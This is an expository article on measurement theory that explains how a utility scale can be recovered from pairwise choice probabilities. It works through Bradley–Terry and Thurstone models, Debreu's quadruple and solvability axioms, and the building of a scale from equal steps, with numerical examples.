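# Recovering a utility function from pairwise choice probabilities

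## What is being recovered, and from what data

People who face the same two options on different occasions do not always pick the same one. Someone who chooses tea over coffee on most mornings may choose coffee on others. A stochastic choice model describes this behaviour using a utility function, which assigns a number to every option, and a rule that turns the numbers of any two options into the probability of choosing one over the other. Psychologists use these models to measure sensations and attitudes, economists to study consumers and gamblers, and developers of language models to turn people's choices between pairs of responses into a training signal. Recovering a utility function means working out the numbers from the choice probabilities, which is possible for only some sets of probabilities.

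*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) lists several other ways to deal with the reversals. A theorist can call every reversal a mistake, argue that the experimenter misdescribed the options (a dollar now and a dollar ten minutes from now are different things), or count the chooser as indifferent whenever the choice reverses. But people reverse their choices so often that the last approach would find indifference nearly everywhere. Davidson and Marschak instead made choice probabilities part of the theory and tried to recover utilities from them.

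### Counts, probabilities and utilities

Suppose one person chooses 100 times between each pair drawn from three alternatives, a, b and c.

| Pair on offer | First chosen | Second chosen | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 73 | 27 | 0.73 |
| b or c | 73 | 27 | 0.73 |
| a or c | 88 | 12 | 0.88 |

The experimenter observes only these counts. To go further, she has to assume that each row reflects a stable binary choice probability P(a,b), the probability that the person chooses a when only a and b are on offer. The person must not tire, learn, or repeat an answer from memory, or the 100 trials are not 100 draws from the same source. Even then, the counts only estimate P. A share of 0.73 from 100 trials has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so the true value could easily be 0.70 or 0.77. If the 100 choices come from 100 people choosing once each, P(a,b) describes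 the population and may not describe any one person in it. The rest of this example uses the observed shares as the true probabilities.

A further assumption is balance, P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1, which means that the chooser never abstains. Experimenters mostly obtain balance by requiring subjects to choose. Davidson and Marschak did this, and considered whether to discard any subject who refused or reject the hypothesis. They did not have to decide, because "all subjects were docile." Balance can also fail when nobody abstains, if the role of an alternative matters. Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, study a chooser who compares a new proposal with an option already in hand. If the option in hand has an advantage because it is already held, a is less likely to beat b as the proposal than as the option in hand, and no single P(a,b) covers both cases.

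What the experimenter wants from all this is a pair of functions. One is the utility u, which gives each alternative a real number. The other is the link F, a strictly increasing function that turns a difference of utilities into a probability:

P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)).

When such a u and F exist, P has a difference representation, also called "strong utility" or the "strong Fechner model" in the literature. Balance requires F to be symmetric, with F(z) + F(−z) = 1, so a utility difference of zero gives a probability of one half. F must be strictly increasing for utility gaps to be recoverable from probabilities, because on a flat stretch different gaps would produce the same probability. Ryan (2018), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, treats the version with flat stretches as a separate, weaker model, which he calls, a little confusingly, the strict Fechner model.

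### Two links from one family

One way to get a difference representation is to assume that the chooser perceives the utility gap with an error. She picks a over b whenever u(a) − u(b) + ε is positive, where ε is random noise that is symmetric around zero and has the same distribution for every pair. The probability of picking a is then the probability that ε exceeds −(u(a) − u(b)). By symmetry, this equals the cumulative distribution function of ε evaluated at u(a) − u(b), so that function is the link.

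Normal noise gives the model of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in its simplest case: P(a,b) = Φ(u(a) − u(b)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and the unit of utility is the standard deviation of the noise. Logistic noise gives the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(a,b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

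The Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent form without utility differences. If the strength of a is v(a) = e^(u(a)), then P(a,b) = v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)), so the odds of a against b are the ratio of their strengths.

For utilities u(a) = 2, u(b) = 1 and u(c) = 0 the two links give:

| Choice | Utility gap | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
| b over c | 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
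| a over c | 2 | 0.881 | 0.977 |

The columns look further apart than they are because one unit of utility is a bigger step under Φ than under σ. Working back from the counts to the utility gaps shows how close the two links are. The inverse of the logistic link is the log of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which turns 0.73 into a gap of 0.995 and 0.88 into a gap of 1.992. The two small gaps add up to 1.989, almost exactly the large gap, so utilities of about 2, 1 and 0 reproduce the whole table of counts. The inverse of the normal link turns 0.73 into 0.613 and 0.88 into 1.175. Here the small gaps add up to 1.226, which implies that a should beat c 89 times in 100 rather than the observed 88. That difference is far smaller than the sampling error, so these counts alone give no grounds for preferring either link.

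Because utility gaps must add up, data can also contradict a model with a known link. With three alternatives, two utility gaps determine the probabilities for all three pairs. With ten alternatives, nine gaps determine all 45 probabilities.

### The ladder of models

Each model in this table places stricter conditions on the choice probabilities than the one above it, and the difference representation is in the middle.

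| Model | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak utility | P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b) |
| Simple scalability | P(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b)), with F strictly increasing in the first utility and strictly decreasing in the second |
| Difference representation | P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), with F strictly increasing |
| Bradley–Terry model | P(a,b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)) |

A weak utility, a notion Ryan credits to Marschak, ranks a above b exactly when P(a,b), the probability of choosing a over b, is greater than one half. No weak utility exists if a is chosen over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 0.6, because no assignment of numbers can match all three majority choices. A weak utility also ignores how far each probability is from one half. For example, if P(a,b) = 0.9, P(b,c) = 0.9 and P(a,c) = 0.6, then assigning 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c gives a weak utility, even though b is chosen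 over c more often than a is.

Simple scalability, from Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, forbids that pattern. If u(a) is greater than u(b), then a must do better than b against every opponent, so P(a,c) would have to exceed 0.9. This assumption about choosers can easily be false. For example, a and c may differ in so many respects that the person finds them hard to compare, while b is easy to compare with either. Simple scalability cannot represent this, because it uses a single number for everything about an alternative that affects its chances. Every model further down the table has the same restriction. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) makes this criticism of the classic characterizations of binary choice, including Debreu's, because the models behind them ignore how easily the chooser can tell particular options apart.

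A worked case from Ryan helps show what the difference representation adds. Four alternatives a, b, c and d have scores 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0, and an alternative with score x beats one with a lower score y with probability 1/2 + x²(x − y)/2. This probability rises with x and falls with y, so the choice probabilities are simply scalable. The factor x² makes the chooser more sensitive to differences near the top of the scale, so a small gap between two good alternatives can have the same effect as a large gap between two poor ones. For example, P(a,b) and P(c,d) are both 0.5625.

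Suppose some utility u and link F gave these probabilities a difference representation. Equal probabilities mean equal utility differences, so u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d). Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives u(a) − u(c) = u(b) − u(d), so P(a,c) and P(b,d) must be equal. But P(a,c) is 0.75 and P(b,d) is about 0.835. This argument doesn't depend on the choice of u or F, so no rescaling of the scores can produce a difference representation. The probabilities do come from a utility function in a reasonable sense, but not from utility differences.

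The last step, to the Bradley–Terry model, adds only the assumption that F is logistic, which is also a sharp restriction. Under the logistic link, the odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. The normal-link probabilities computed above break this rule. P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both 0.841, which gives odds of about 5.3 to 1. The square of those odds is about 28 to 1, so P(a,c) would have to be 0.966, but the normal link gives 0.977. Baldassi and colleagues state the same restriction in terms of cycles. Over independent choices, the person must be as likely to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a as to prefer b to a, c to b and a to c. In the table of counts, the two cycles have probabilities 0.0639 and 0.0642, about as close as whole-number counts out of 100 allow.

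### What kind of scale comes out

In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes divide every measurement problem into two questions: whether numbers exist that represent the data, and how much freedom remains in choosing them. The scale type describes that freedom. An ordinal scale represents only order, so any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers represents the data equally well. On an interval scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Luce and Suppes use temperature as the example. 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, but the step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and the steps remain equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, only the unit is arbitrary. Age has a ratio scale because it is counted from birth, so "twice as old" means the same in months as in years.

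Weak utility is ordinal. The utility in a simply scalable model is also ordinal, even though that model demands much more, because any increasing transformation of u leaves the probabilities unchanged if F is adjusted to compensate. The difference representation is the first model in the table in which the sizes of the utility gaps are meaningful. If u and F fit the probabilities, so does αu + β for any positive α, with the link F rescaled to match. In the general case, with enough alternatives, no other changes to u preserve the fit, so u is an interval scale. For example, a ranking of a, b and c would fit utilities 2, 1, 0 and also 2, 1.9, 0. The equal shares of 0.73 rule out the second set under any link, because equal probabilities require equal gaps.

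With only a few alternatives and no known link, though, the utility gaps are determined much less precisely than the phrase "interval scale" suggests. Davidson and Marschak show this with an example of three alternatives. In a version with different numbers, P(a,b) = 0.80, P(b,c) = 0.65 and P(a,c) = 0.88, and we can set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0. The order of the probabilities implies that the gap from a to b exceeds the gap from b to c, so u(b) lies between 0 and 1/2, but nothing narrows the range further. Assuming either a logistic or a normal link puts u(b) at about 0.31. Reaching that precision without assuming a link requires more alternatives to fill in the gaps.

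Knowing the link also fixes the unit of utility. Baldassi and colleagues prove that in the logistic case the utility is unique up to an additive constant, so only the zero is arbitrary. The strengths v = e^u then form a ratio scale, and "a is twice as strong as b" means that a beats b two times out of three. Their model also covers pairs in which one alternative always wins, and there the utility is only ordinal. We can infer the size of a utility difference only when a person's choices are inconsistent, so someone who always chose the same way would reveal only a ranking.

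Davidson and Marschak point out that utility gaps cannot sensibly be measured from choices people make every time. Practically everyone always takes six cents over five cents, and a large sum of money over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition makes the two utility gaps equal, which is absurd. Davidson and Marschak therefore keep all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and admit that they have no general repair for sets of alternatives that break this rule. A recovered gap measures how reliably the chooser picks one thing over another. This may often correspond to how much more she wants it, but the probabilities alone do not establish that.

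Inferring utility differences from choices went against the prevailing view in mid-century economics, which was that choices reveal only an order of preference and that talk of amounts is unnecessary. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) interpret the philosopher Patrick Suppes as opposing this ordinalist view, with stochastic choice as one of his ways to obtain a utility function that does more than rank options.

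### Where the question came from

Psychologists used people's confusion between stimuli to measure sensation before the method was applied to preferences. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the mid-nineteenth century, took as his unit of sensation the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a weight or a light that a person reliably detects. Later psychophysicists generalized this into an adage that Davidson and Marschak quote: differences that people notice equally often are equal, unless they notice them always or never. In 1927 Thurstone showed that the method needs no physical scale, so it works for the seriousness of crimes as well as the heaviness of weights. In the 1950s economists also began to model the consumer as probabilistic, influenced partly by psychologists' experiments on choice, as the history *Probabilising the consumer* recounts. These scales all rested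 on the assumption that there was something to measure. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, Debreu (1958) asked which choice probabilities come from utility differences, without assuming a particular shape for the function that relates the two. His answer combines a condition on sets of four alternatives with the assumption that the alternatives leave no gaps.

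## The axioms the probabilities must satisfy

In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, Debreu assumes that we know the choice probability P(a,b) for every pair of alternatives in a set, but nothing about utilities or links. His theorem puts three conditions on these probabilities.

1. Balance: P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1.
2. The quadruple condition: if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).
3. Solvability: if P(a,b) ≥ ρ ≥ P(a,c) for some real number ρ, then some alternative d has P(a,d) = ρ.

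If all three hold for all alternatives, then there is a real-valued function u such that

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Any other function with this property has the form αu + β with α positive, so u is an interval scale.

We can derive a link function F from this statement. Pairs with the same utility gap have the same probability, so let F(z) be the probability for a gap of z. F is strictly increasing because larger gaps have larger probabilities, and balance makes it symmetric. Ryan calls a function u of this kind a strong utility, and notes that a strong utility exists exactly when a difference representation does. He also explains that solvability is the condition that makes F continuous.

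An axiom can be necessary or structural. Every P with a difference representation satisfies the necessary axioms, so one genuine violation rules out every possible u and F. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) defines a structural axiom as one that excludes some cases the representation would allow. If a structural axiom fails, the theorem no longer applies, but u and F may still exist. The quadruple condition is necessary and solvability is structural. Balance is necessary if the link has to be symmetric, as it does here.

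### The quadruple condition

Suppose that P has a difference representation and that P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d). Since F is strictly increasing,

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives

u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d),

and so P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d). The only change is that b and c have traded places. Trading them back reverses the argument, so the implication runs in both directions, and P(a,b) = P(c,d) exactly when P(a,c) = P(b,d).

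The four alternatives need not all be different. Balance with a = b gives P(a,a) = 1/2, which Ryan treats as a convention with no behavioural meaning, since nobody chooses between an option and itself. With this convention, if P(a,b) ≥ 1/2, then P(a,b) ≥ P(c,c) for every c. The quadruple condition then gives P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c), so a does at least as well as b against every alternative.

Suppose that P(b,c) ≥ 1/2 as well. Then P(b,c) ≥ P(a,a), so P(b,a) ≥ P(c,a), and by balance P(a,c) ≥ P(a,b). Together, the two results give strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then P(a,c) is at least as large as either.

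Strong stochastic transitivity does not guarantee a difference representation, although it is much easier to check because it involves only three alternatives at a time. Ryan's example with the scores 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0 satisfies it but has no such representation. In that example, an alternative with score x beats one with a lower score y with probability 1/2 + x²(x − y)/2. For three alternatives a, b and c with scores x ≥ y ≥ z, P(a,c) exceeds one half by x²(x − z)/2. This is at least x²(x − y)/2, the excess for a over b, because z ≤ y. It is also at least y²(y − z)/2, the excess for b over c, because x ≥ y. So strong stochastic transitivity holds for every triple.

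Balance holds too. Solvability also holds if the scores fill the interval from 0 to 1, because the choice probability varies continuously with the other alternative's score. Only the quadruple condition among Debreu's axioms fails, because P(a,b) equals P(c,d) but P(a,c) and P(b,d) differ. An experimenter who tested this chooser only for strong stochastic transitivity, which involves three alternatives at a time, would not detect the failure.

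### Pairs as objects with two factors

The difference representation is a special case of additive conjoint measurement, the theory of attributes that depend on two or more factors. Luce and Suppes give the example of a reward whose appeal depends on its size and on the delay before it arrives. If we can only rank combinations of size and delay, the theory gives conditions under which we can assign a number to each size and each delay so that one combination ranks above another exactly when its sum is larger. Debreu gave such conditions in 1960 using topology, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey independently gave algebraic ones in 1964.

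A pair (a,b) can be treated as a combination of this sort, with the alternative a and its opponent b as the factors and the probability P(a,b) as the attribute. A difference representation is then an additive representation in which a contributes u(a) and b contributes −u(b).

Additivity requires independence, which means that if a does better than a′ against one opponent, it does better against all of them. Luce and Suppes explain why independence is not enough. Suppose we plot the attribute against one factor, with a separate curve for each level of the other. Under independence, the curves never cross. Additivity also requires that some rescaling of the axes turn them all into parallel straight lines, which is impossible for many families of curves that never cross.

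A stronger requirement is double cancellation. For choice probabilities, it reads: if P(a,e) ≥ P(b,d) and P(b,f) ≥ P(c,e), then P(a,f) ≥ P(c,d). To derive it from the representation, write the two premises as utility gaps:

u(a) − u(e) ≥ u(b) − u(d)

u(b) − u(f) ≥ u(c) − u(e)

When we add these inequalities, u(b) and u(e) cancel, leaving the conclusion, u(a) − u(f) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Luce and Suppes use the version with equalities, called the Thomsen condition. They note that it need not be assumed separately when there are three or more factors, but a pair of alternatives has only two.

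The quadruple condition is double cancellation with some of the alternatives repeated. One instance of double cancellation is that if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) and P(c,c) ≥ P(b,b), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d). Under balance, P(c,c) and P(b,b) are both one half, so the second premise is always true, and dropping it leaves the quadruple condition.

Without balance, double cancellation does not guarantee a single utility function. Suppose the chooser already has b and is offered a, and that P(a,b) = σ(f(a) − g(b)), where f measures an alternative's appeal as a proposal and g its appeal as a possession. These probabilities are additive, so they satisfy double cancellation. But f and g may rank the alternatives differently, and then no single utility function covers both roles. Balance rules this out by fixing P(a,a) at one half, which makes f and g the same function. If balance fails only because possession gives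 every alternative the same advantage, then f and g differ by a constant. The probabilities still depend on utility differences, but the link F has F(0) below one half.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is another condition that comes from adding inequalities. If P(a,b) ≥ P(a′,b′) and P(b,c) ≥ P(b′,c′), then P(a,c) ≥ P(a′,c′). In terms of utilities, the premises are

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(a′) − u(b′)

u(b) − u(c) ≥ u(b′) − u(c′)

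and adding them removes u(b) from the left and u(b′) from the right. Luce and Suppes single out this axiom because it shows how to combine differences when there is nothing physical to combine. Two rods laid end to end make a longer rod. In the same way, the interval from a to b followed by the interval from b to c makes the interval from a to c, and monotonicity ensures that longer parts make a longer whole.

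We can also derive monotonicity from the quadruple condition without using utilities. Applying it to each premise gives P(a,a′) ≥ P(b,b′) and P(b,b′) ≥ P(c,c′). Hence P(a,a′) ≥ P(c,c′), and applying the condition once more gives P(a,c) ≥ P(a′,c′).

The reverse does not hold in general. If Ryan's four alternatives are the only ones on offer, no two triples violate monotonicity, even though the quadruple condition fails. Violations appear once we add alternatives with other scores:

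| Scores of the three alternatives | Highest over middle | Middle over lowest | Highest over lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9 and 0.56 | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.720 |
| 0.8, 0.65 and 0 | 0.548 | 0.637 | 0.756 |

The triple in the top row has the larger probability on both short steps but the smaller one on the long step, which violates monotonicity. So an axiom system built on monotonicity depends more heavily on having a set of alternatives rich enough to reveal such violations.

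### The algebraic-difference theorem

David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky built such a system in chapter 4 of the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Their theorem is about rankings of pairs, and the ranking need not come from choices. For example, a listener might judge directly which of two pairs of tones is further apart. The table gives the five axioms for pairs ranked by choice probability.

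| Axiom | For choice probabilities | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Any two pairs can be ranked, and the ranking is transitive | Necessary |
| Reversal | If P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(d,c) ≥ P(b,a) | Necessary |
| Monotonicity | If P(a,b) ≥ P(a′,b′) and P(b,c) ≥ P(b′,c′), then P(a,c) ≥ P(a′,c′) | Necessary |
| Solvability | If P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) ≥ 1/2, then there are d′ and d″ with P(a,d′) = P(c,d) = P(d″,b) | Structural |
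| Archimedean axiom | A standard sequence, in which neighbours are all the same non-zero step apart, is finite if it stays within bounds | Necessary |

The conclusion is the same as Debreu's: a utility u exists whose differences rank the pairs correctly, and it is an interval scale.

The first two axioms hold automatically here. Probabilities are numbers, so their order is transitive, and reversal follows from balance by subtracting both sides of the inequality from 1. Both axioms can fail when people judge differences directly. A listener might judge one gap between tones larger than a second, the second larger than a third, and the third larger than the first, and no utility differences could match those judgments. Without reversal, the gap from b up to a could rank above the gap from d up to c, and the gap from a down to b could also rank above the gap from c down to d, when it should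 rank below. Without monotonicity, we get choosers like Ryan's, for whom each of two successive gaps can be larger than its counterpart while the combined gap is smaller.

### Two kinds of solvability

The algebraic solvability axiom in the table is weaker than Debreu's, which requires every real number between two attained probabilities to be attained too. The algebraic axiom requires only that, if the step from d to c is no longer than the step from b to a, we can mark off a step of the d-to-c length inside the step from b to a, starting from either end.

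Another of Ryan's examples satisfies the algebraic version and not Debreu's. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and

- P(a,b) = 3/4 + (a − b)/4 if a is greater than b,
- P(a,b) = 1/2 if a = b,
- P(a,b) = 1/4 + (a − b)/4 if a is less than b.

However slight the advantage, this chooser picks the better alternative more than three times out of four. A larger gap always has a larger probability, so the function u(a) = a is a strong utility for these probabilities, and a difference representation exists. Its link jumps at zero, from close to 1/4 just below zero to 1/2 at zero and close to 3/4 just above.

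Debreu's solvability fails because of the jump. The alternative 0.5 beats 0.3 with probability 0.8 and itself with probability 0.5, but it beats no alternative with probability 0.6. Steps can still be copied, because any gap that fits between two numbers can be marked off from either of them. The algebraic theorem therefore applies to this chooser, but Debreu's theorem does not.

The algebraic version is not necessary either. For example, three alternatives could have P(a,b) = 0.80, P(b,c) = 0.65 and P(a,c) = 0.88. The step from c to b is shorter than the step from b to a, so solvability requires an alternative that a beats with probability 0.65, and there isn't one. A difference representation still exists, but without a known link it determines u(b) only loosely. When the steps are equal, as in the example where a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.73, three alternatives are enough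 to satisfy the axiom, and the scale is unique.

Without solvability, we may also lose the guarantee that a representation exists. On some finite sets, all the necessary conditions given so far hold but no u exists, so we have to check longer chains of inequalities, which we discuss with the construction of the scale.

Adding more alternatives does not always make solvability hold. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two factors, one a real number and the other a rational number, in which combinations are ranked by the sum of the two. The combination (√2, 0) ranks between (0, 0) and (0, 2), but matching it by changing only the second number of (0, 0) would require setting that number to √2, which is irrational. Solvability therefore fails, even though the ranking is additive and the rational numbers are dense.

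Both versions of solvability above are "restricted" in Ghosh and colleagues' terms, because they guarantee a solution only when existing alternatives lie on either side of it. Unrestricted solvability drops this requirement. For choice probabilities, it would mean that every alternative, however good, loses to something else by any margin found elsewhere in the set, so the scale could have no top or bottom. Ryan's alternatives from 0 to 1 would fail this condition, because nothing beats 1. Ghosh and colleagues quote Luce and Louis Narens, who admitted in 1983 that they had once wrongly expected results under weaker solvability to differ little from the unrestricted case.

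Debreu's version requires an uncountable set of alternatives, which is a limitation in applications. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to this requirement in *DPO Unchained*, a paper on training language models from human choices. Unless every choice probability is 1/2, the probabilities have to fill an interval of real numbers, and each of them needs its own alternative. Quantities of money or sugar can come close to meeting this requirement, but a list of twenty wines cannot.

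### Why Debreu needs no Archimedean axiom

The Archimedean axiom rules out differences that are infinitely larger than others. It is necessary because utilities are real numbers. If each step of a standard sequence adds the same positive amount δ to utility, then n steps add nδ, which exceeds any fixed bound once n is large enough. Luce and Suppes describe the axiom as the condition that makes the things measured commensurable. They class it as not directly testable, since nobody can observe an infinite sequence of choices.

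It is easy to construct a chooser who violates it. Suppose that every alternative has a major score and a minor score, both whole numbers, and that

P(a,b) = σ(3m + n/(1 + |n|)),

where m is a's lead over b in the major score and n is its lead in the minor score. The term n/(1 + |n|) always lies between −1 and 1. With equal major scores, no minor lead can raise the probability above σ(1), about 0.731. With a lead of one major point, the probability stays above σ(2), about 0.881, however far behind a is in the minor score. In effect, the minor score only breaks ties.

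These probabilities satisfy balance, the quadruple condition, monotonicity and the algebraic version of solvability, but no utility function fits them. When two alternatives have equal major scores and one is a minor point ahead, that one always wins with probability 0.622, so each minor point would have to add the same positive amount to utility. Enough minor points would then outweigh a major point, which never happens with these probabilities.

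Debreu's solvability axiom excludes this chooser, because no alternative attains a probability between 0.731 and 0.881. Together with his other two axioms, it excludes every such case. Suppose that a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on form an endless standard sequence, in which each alternative beats the one before it with the same probability p, greater than one half. Suppose also that there is an alternative b that no member of the sequence beats with probability greater than one half. We can derive a contradiction as follows.

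1. The probabilities P(aₙ, a₁) rise with n but never exceed P(b, a₁). They therefore have a least upper bound, a real number ρ.
2. By solvability and balance, some alternative s has P(s, a₁) = ρ. Solvability also gives an alternative t one step below s, with P(s,t) = p.
3. Since s beats t, P(t, a₁) is less than ρ. The sequence gets as close to ρ as we like, so some aₙ lies above t.
4. The step from aₙ to aₙ₊₁ equals the step from t to s. The quadruple condition then gives P(aₙ₊₁, s) = P(aₙ, t), which is greater than one half.
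5. So aₙ₊₁ beats s, and P(aₙ₊₁, a₁) is greater than ρ. But ρ was an upper bound.

The second step relies on the strength of Debreu's solvability axiom. The least upper bound ρ exists because probabilities are real numbers, and the axiom guarantees an alternative that attains it. The algebraic version of solvability only guarantees copies of steps that already exist, and those steps need not have probability ρ, so Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky have to assume the Archimedean axiom separately.

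### When some pairs cannot be compared

Both theorems require a probability for every pair, which real data often lack. People may decline to choose between two very different things, or one alternative may always win. Davidson and Marschak had no general solution for the second case.

Doignon and Falmagne's *Difference measurement and simple scalability with restricted solvability* (1974) develops a version of the theory that can work locally. A related result is Theorem 2 in chapter 17 of the second volume of *Foundations of Measurement*. That volume is by Suppes, Krantz, Luce and Tversky, in that order, and is dated 1989, but Luce and Suppes give 1990, and Zhou and colleagues cite it with the authors in the first volume's order.

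Zhou and colleagues restate the theorem in order to apply it to lotteries. They call two alternatives comparable when nobody abstains, so that P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. Here "a beats b" means that P(a,b) is at least one half. For plain alternatives, the conditions are:

- Local comparability: every alternative is comparable with itself. If a is comparable with b and with c, and a beats both or loses to both, then b and c are comparable.
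- Connectedness: if a beats b, then a chain of alternatives leads from a down to b, and each member of the chain is comparable with the next and beats it.
- Monotonicity: suppose that a, b and c are all comparable with one another, that a′ is comparable with b′, and that b′ is comparable with c′. If P(a,b) ≥ P(a′,b′) and P(b,c) ≥ P(b′,c′), then a′ and c′ are comparable, and P(a,c) ≥ P(a′,c′).
- Solvability: any probability between two that are attained against the same alternative is attained against it too.

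Under such conditions, the comparable pairs have the same order by utility difference as by choice probability. If all pairs are comparable, the setting is Debreu's.

Suppose, for example, that a person lifting two weights sometimes confuses them if they are less than 50 grams apart and never does otherwise, and that two weights count as comparable only if she sometimes confuses them. If two weights are both lighter than a third by less than 50 grams, they are less than 50 grams apart and therefore comparable, as local comparability requires. She never confuses 300 grams with 500, but a chain of weights, each less than 50 grams from the next, connects them, and we can add up the differences. Zhou and colleagues give a similar example in which two candidates for conference speaker may be too different to compare directly, but a series of other candidates with gradually changing profiles links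 them.

The monotonicity condition is too strong as Zhou and colleagues state it, because they put no restriction on the direction of the triples. Suppose that a person is choosing the heavier weight, and let a′, b′ and c′ weigh 100, 140 and 180 grams. Then P(a′,b′) and P(b′,c′) are both below one half. Any three nearby weights a, b and c in descending order satisfy the premises, so the condition would make the 100-gram and 180-gram weights comparable, which they are not. Repeating the argument would make any two weights connected by a chain comparable, so comparability would no longer be local. Restricting monotonicity to triples in which each alternative beats the next solves the problem.

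The inequality in monotonicity is necessary, for the same reason as before. The conditions specifying which pairs are comparable are structural, since an experimenter may never have offered some pair, and that doesn't affect whether utilities exist. But a unique scale requires some form of connectedness. If the alternatives fall into two groups with no comparable pair between them, we can add any constant to all the utilities in one group without changing any prediction, and we cannot tell from the data which group contains the better alternatives.

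## Building the utility scale

Debreu's theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but an experimenter still has to find it. When the alternatives vary continuously, she can build the scale like a ruler, by picking a unit, marking it off repeatedly, and then dividing the intervals.

Sums of money vary almost continuously, but people who know both amounts almost always take the larger one. So suppose the money is coins in glass jars. The chooser glances at two jars, picks one and keeps the contents. She wants the jar with more money, but often misjudges which jar that is when the amounts are close.

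### Marking off equal steps

The experimenter starts with a jar containing $10, which we call a₀, and chooses a probability above one half, such as 0.6.

1. By trial and error, she finds a jar a₁ with P(a₁,a₀) = 0.6.
2. She finds a jar a₂ with P(a₂,a₁) = 0.6, and continues until no jar beats the last one that often.
3. She does the same downwards, starting with a jar a₋₁ for which P(a₀,a₋₁) = 0.6.
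4. She assigns u(aₙ) = n.

The jars form a standard sequence. For one imaginary chooser, the results are:

| Jar | Contents | Utility | Probability of beating a₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | $10.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
| a₁ | $11.00 | 1 | 0.600 |
| a₂ | $12.10 | 2 | 0.692 |
| a₃ | $13.31 | 3 | 0.771 |
| a₄ | $14.64 | 4 | 0.835 |
| a₅ | $16.11 | 5 | 0.884 |

The last column gives the link for positive n, since F(n) = P(aₙ,a₀), and balance gives it for negative n, since F(−n) = 1 − F(n). The experimenter has measured the link without assuming anything about its shape. Here the odds of choosing aₙ over a₀ grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so the link is logistic. With normally distributed noise, the fifth jar would have been chosen over a₀ with probability 0.897.

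Solvability supplies each new jar. If some jar beats a₀ with a probability of at least 0.6, then 0.6 lies between that probability and the one half with which a₀ "beats" itself, so some jar attains it exactly. (Debreu's axiom holds the first alternative fixed and varies the second, but balance lets us swap them.)

The quadruple condition ensures that the probability of choosing one jar over another depends only on how many steps above the other it is. By construction, P(aₙ₊₁,aₙ) and P(aₘ₊₁,aₘ) are both 0.6. The condition then gives P(aₙ₊₁,aₘ₊₁) = P(aₙ,aₘ), so moving both jars up one step leaves the probability unchanged. For example, a₂ is chosen over a₀, a₃ over a₁ and a₅ over a₃ with the same probability, 0.692. For Ryan's chooser, who is more sensitive near the top of the scale, the probability for two steps would depend on where the steps were.

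Debreu's version of solvability implies the Archimedean axiom, which ensures that every jar lies either between two neighbouring members of the sequence or less than one step beyond the last one.

### Dividing the steps

To refine the scale, the experimenter looks for midpoints. A jar m is the midpoint of a and b if P(a,m) = P(m,b), and its utility is then the average of u(a) and u(b). The midpoint of the $10 and $11 jars contains $10.49. It is chosen over the $10 jar with probability 0.55, and the $11 jar is chosen over it with the same probability, so its utility is 1/2, and F(1/2) = 0.55.

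Suppose we want the utility of a jar containing $13, which lies between a₂ and a₃. The midpoint of a₂ and a₃ contains $12.69, and the $13 jar beats it more than half the time, so its utility is between 2.5 and 3. Two more midpoints, one a fraction of a cent under $13 and the other at $13.15, narrow the range to between 2.75 and 2.875. Ten halvings would fix the utility to within a thousandth of a step if the experimenter could measure the probabilities without sampling error.

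Debreu's solvability condition guarantees that midpoints exist. Suppose that a beats b, and let m move up from b to a. P(m,b) rises from one half to P(a,b), while P(a,m) falls from P(a,b) to one half, and each takes every value in between. Plotting P(a,m) against P(m,b) therefore gives a falling curve without jumps, since a jump would skip some values. The curve must cross the line on which the two probabilities are equal, and the value of m at the crossing is the midpoint.

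The weaker, algebraic version of solvability doesn't guarantee midpoints. Alternatives whose utilities are the whole numbers satisfy it, but no alternative lies halfway between neighbours. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) includes the existence of midpoints among its axioms for infinite sets, along with the quadruple condition and an Archimedean axiom. The Archimedean axiom is needed here too, because otherwise a jar could lie above a₀ but below every midpoint, however many times we halved the step.

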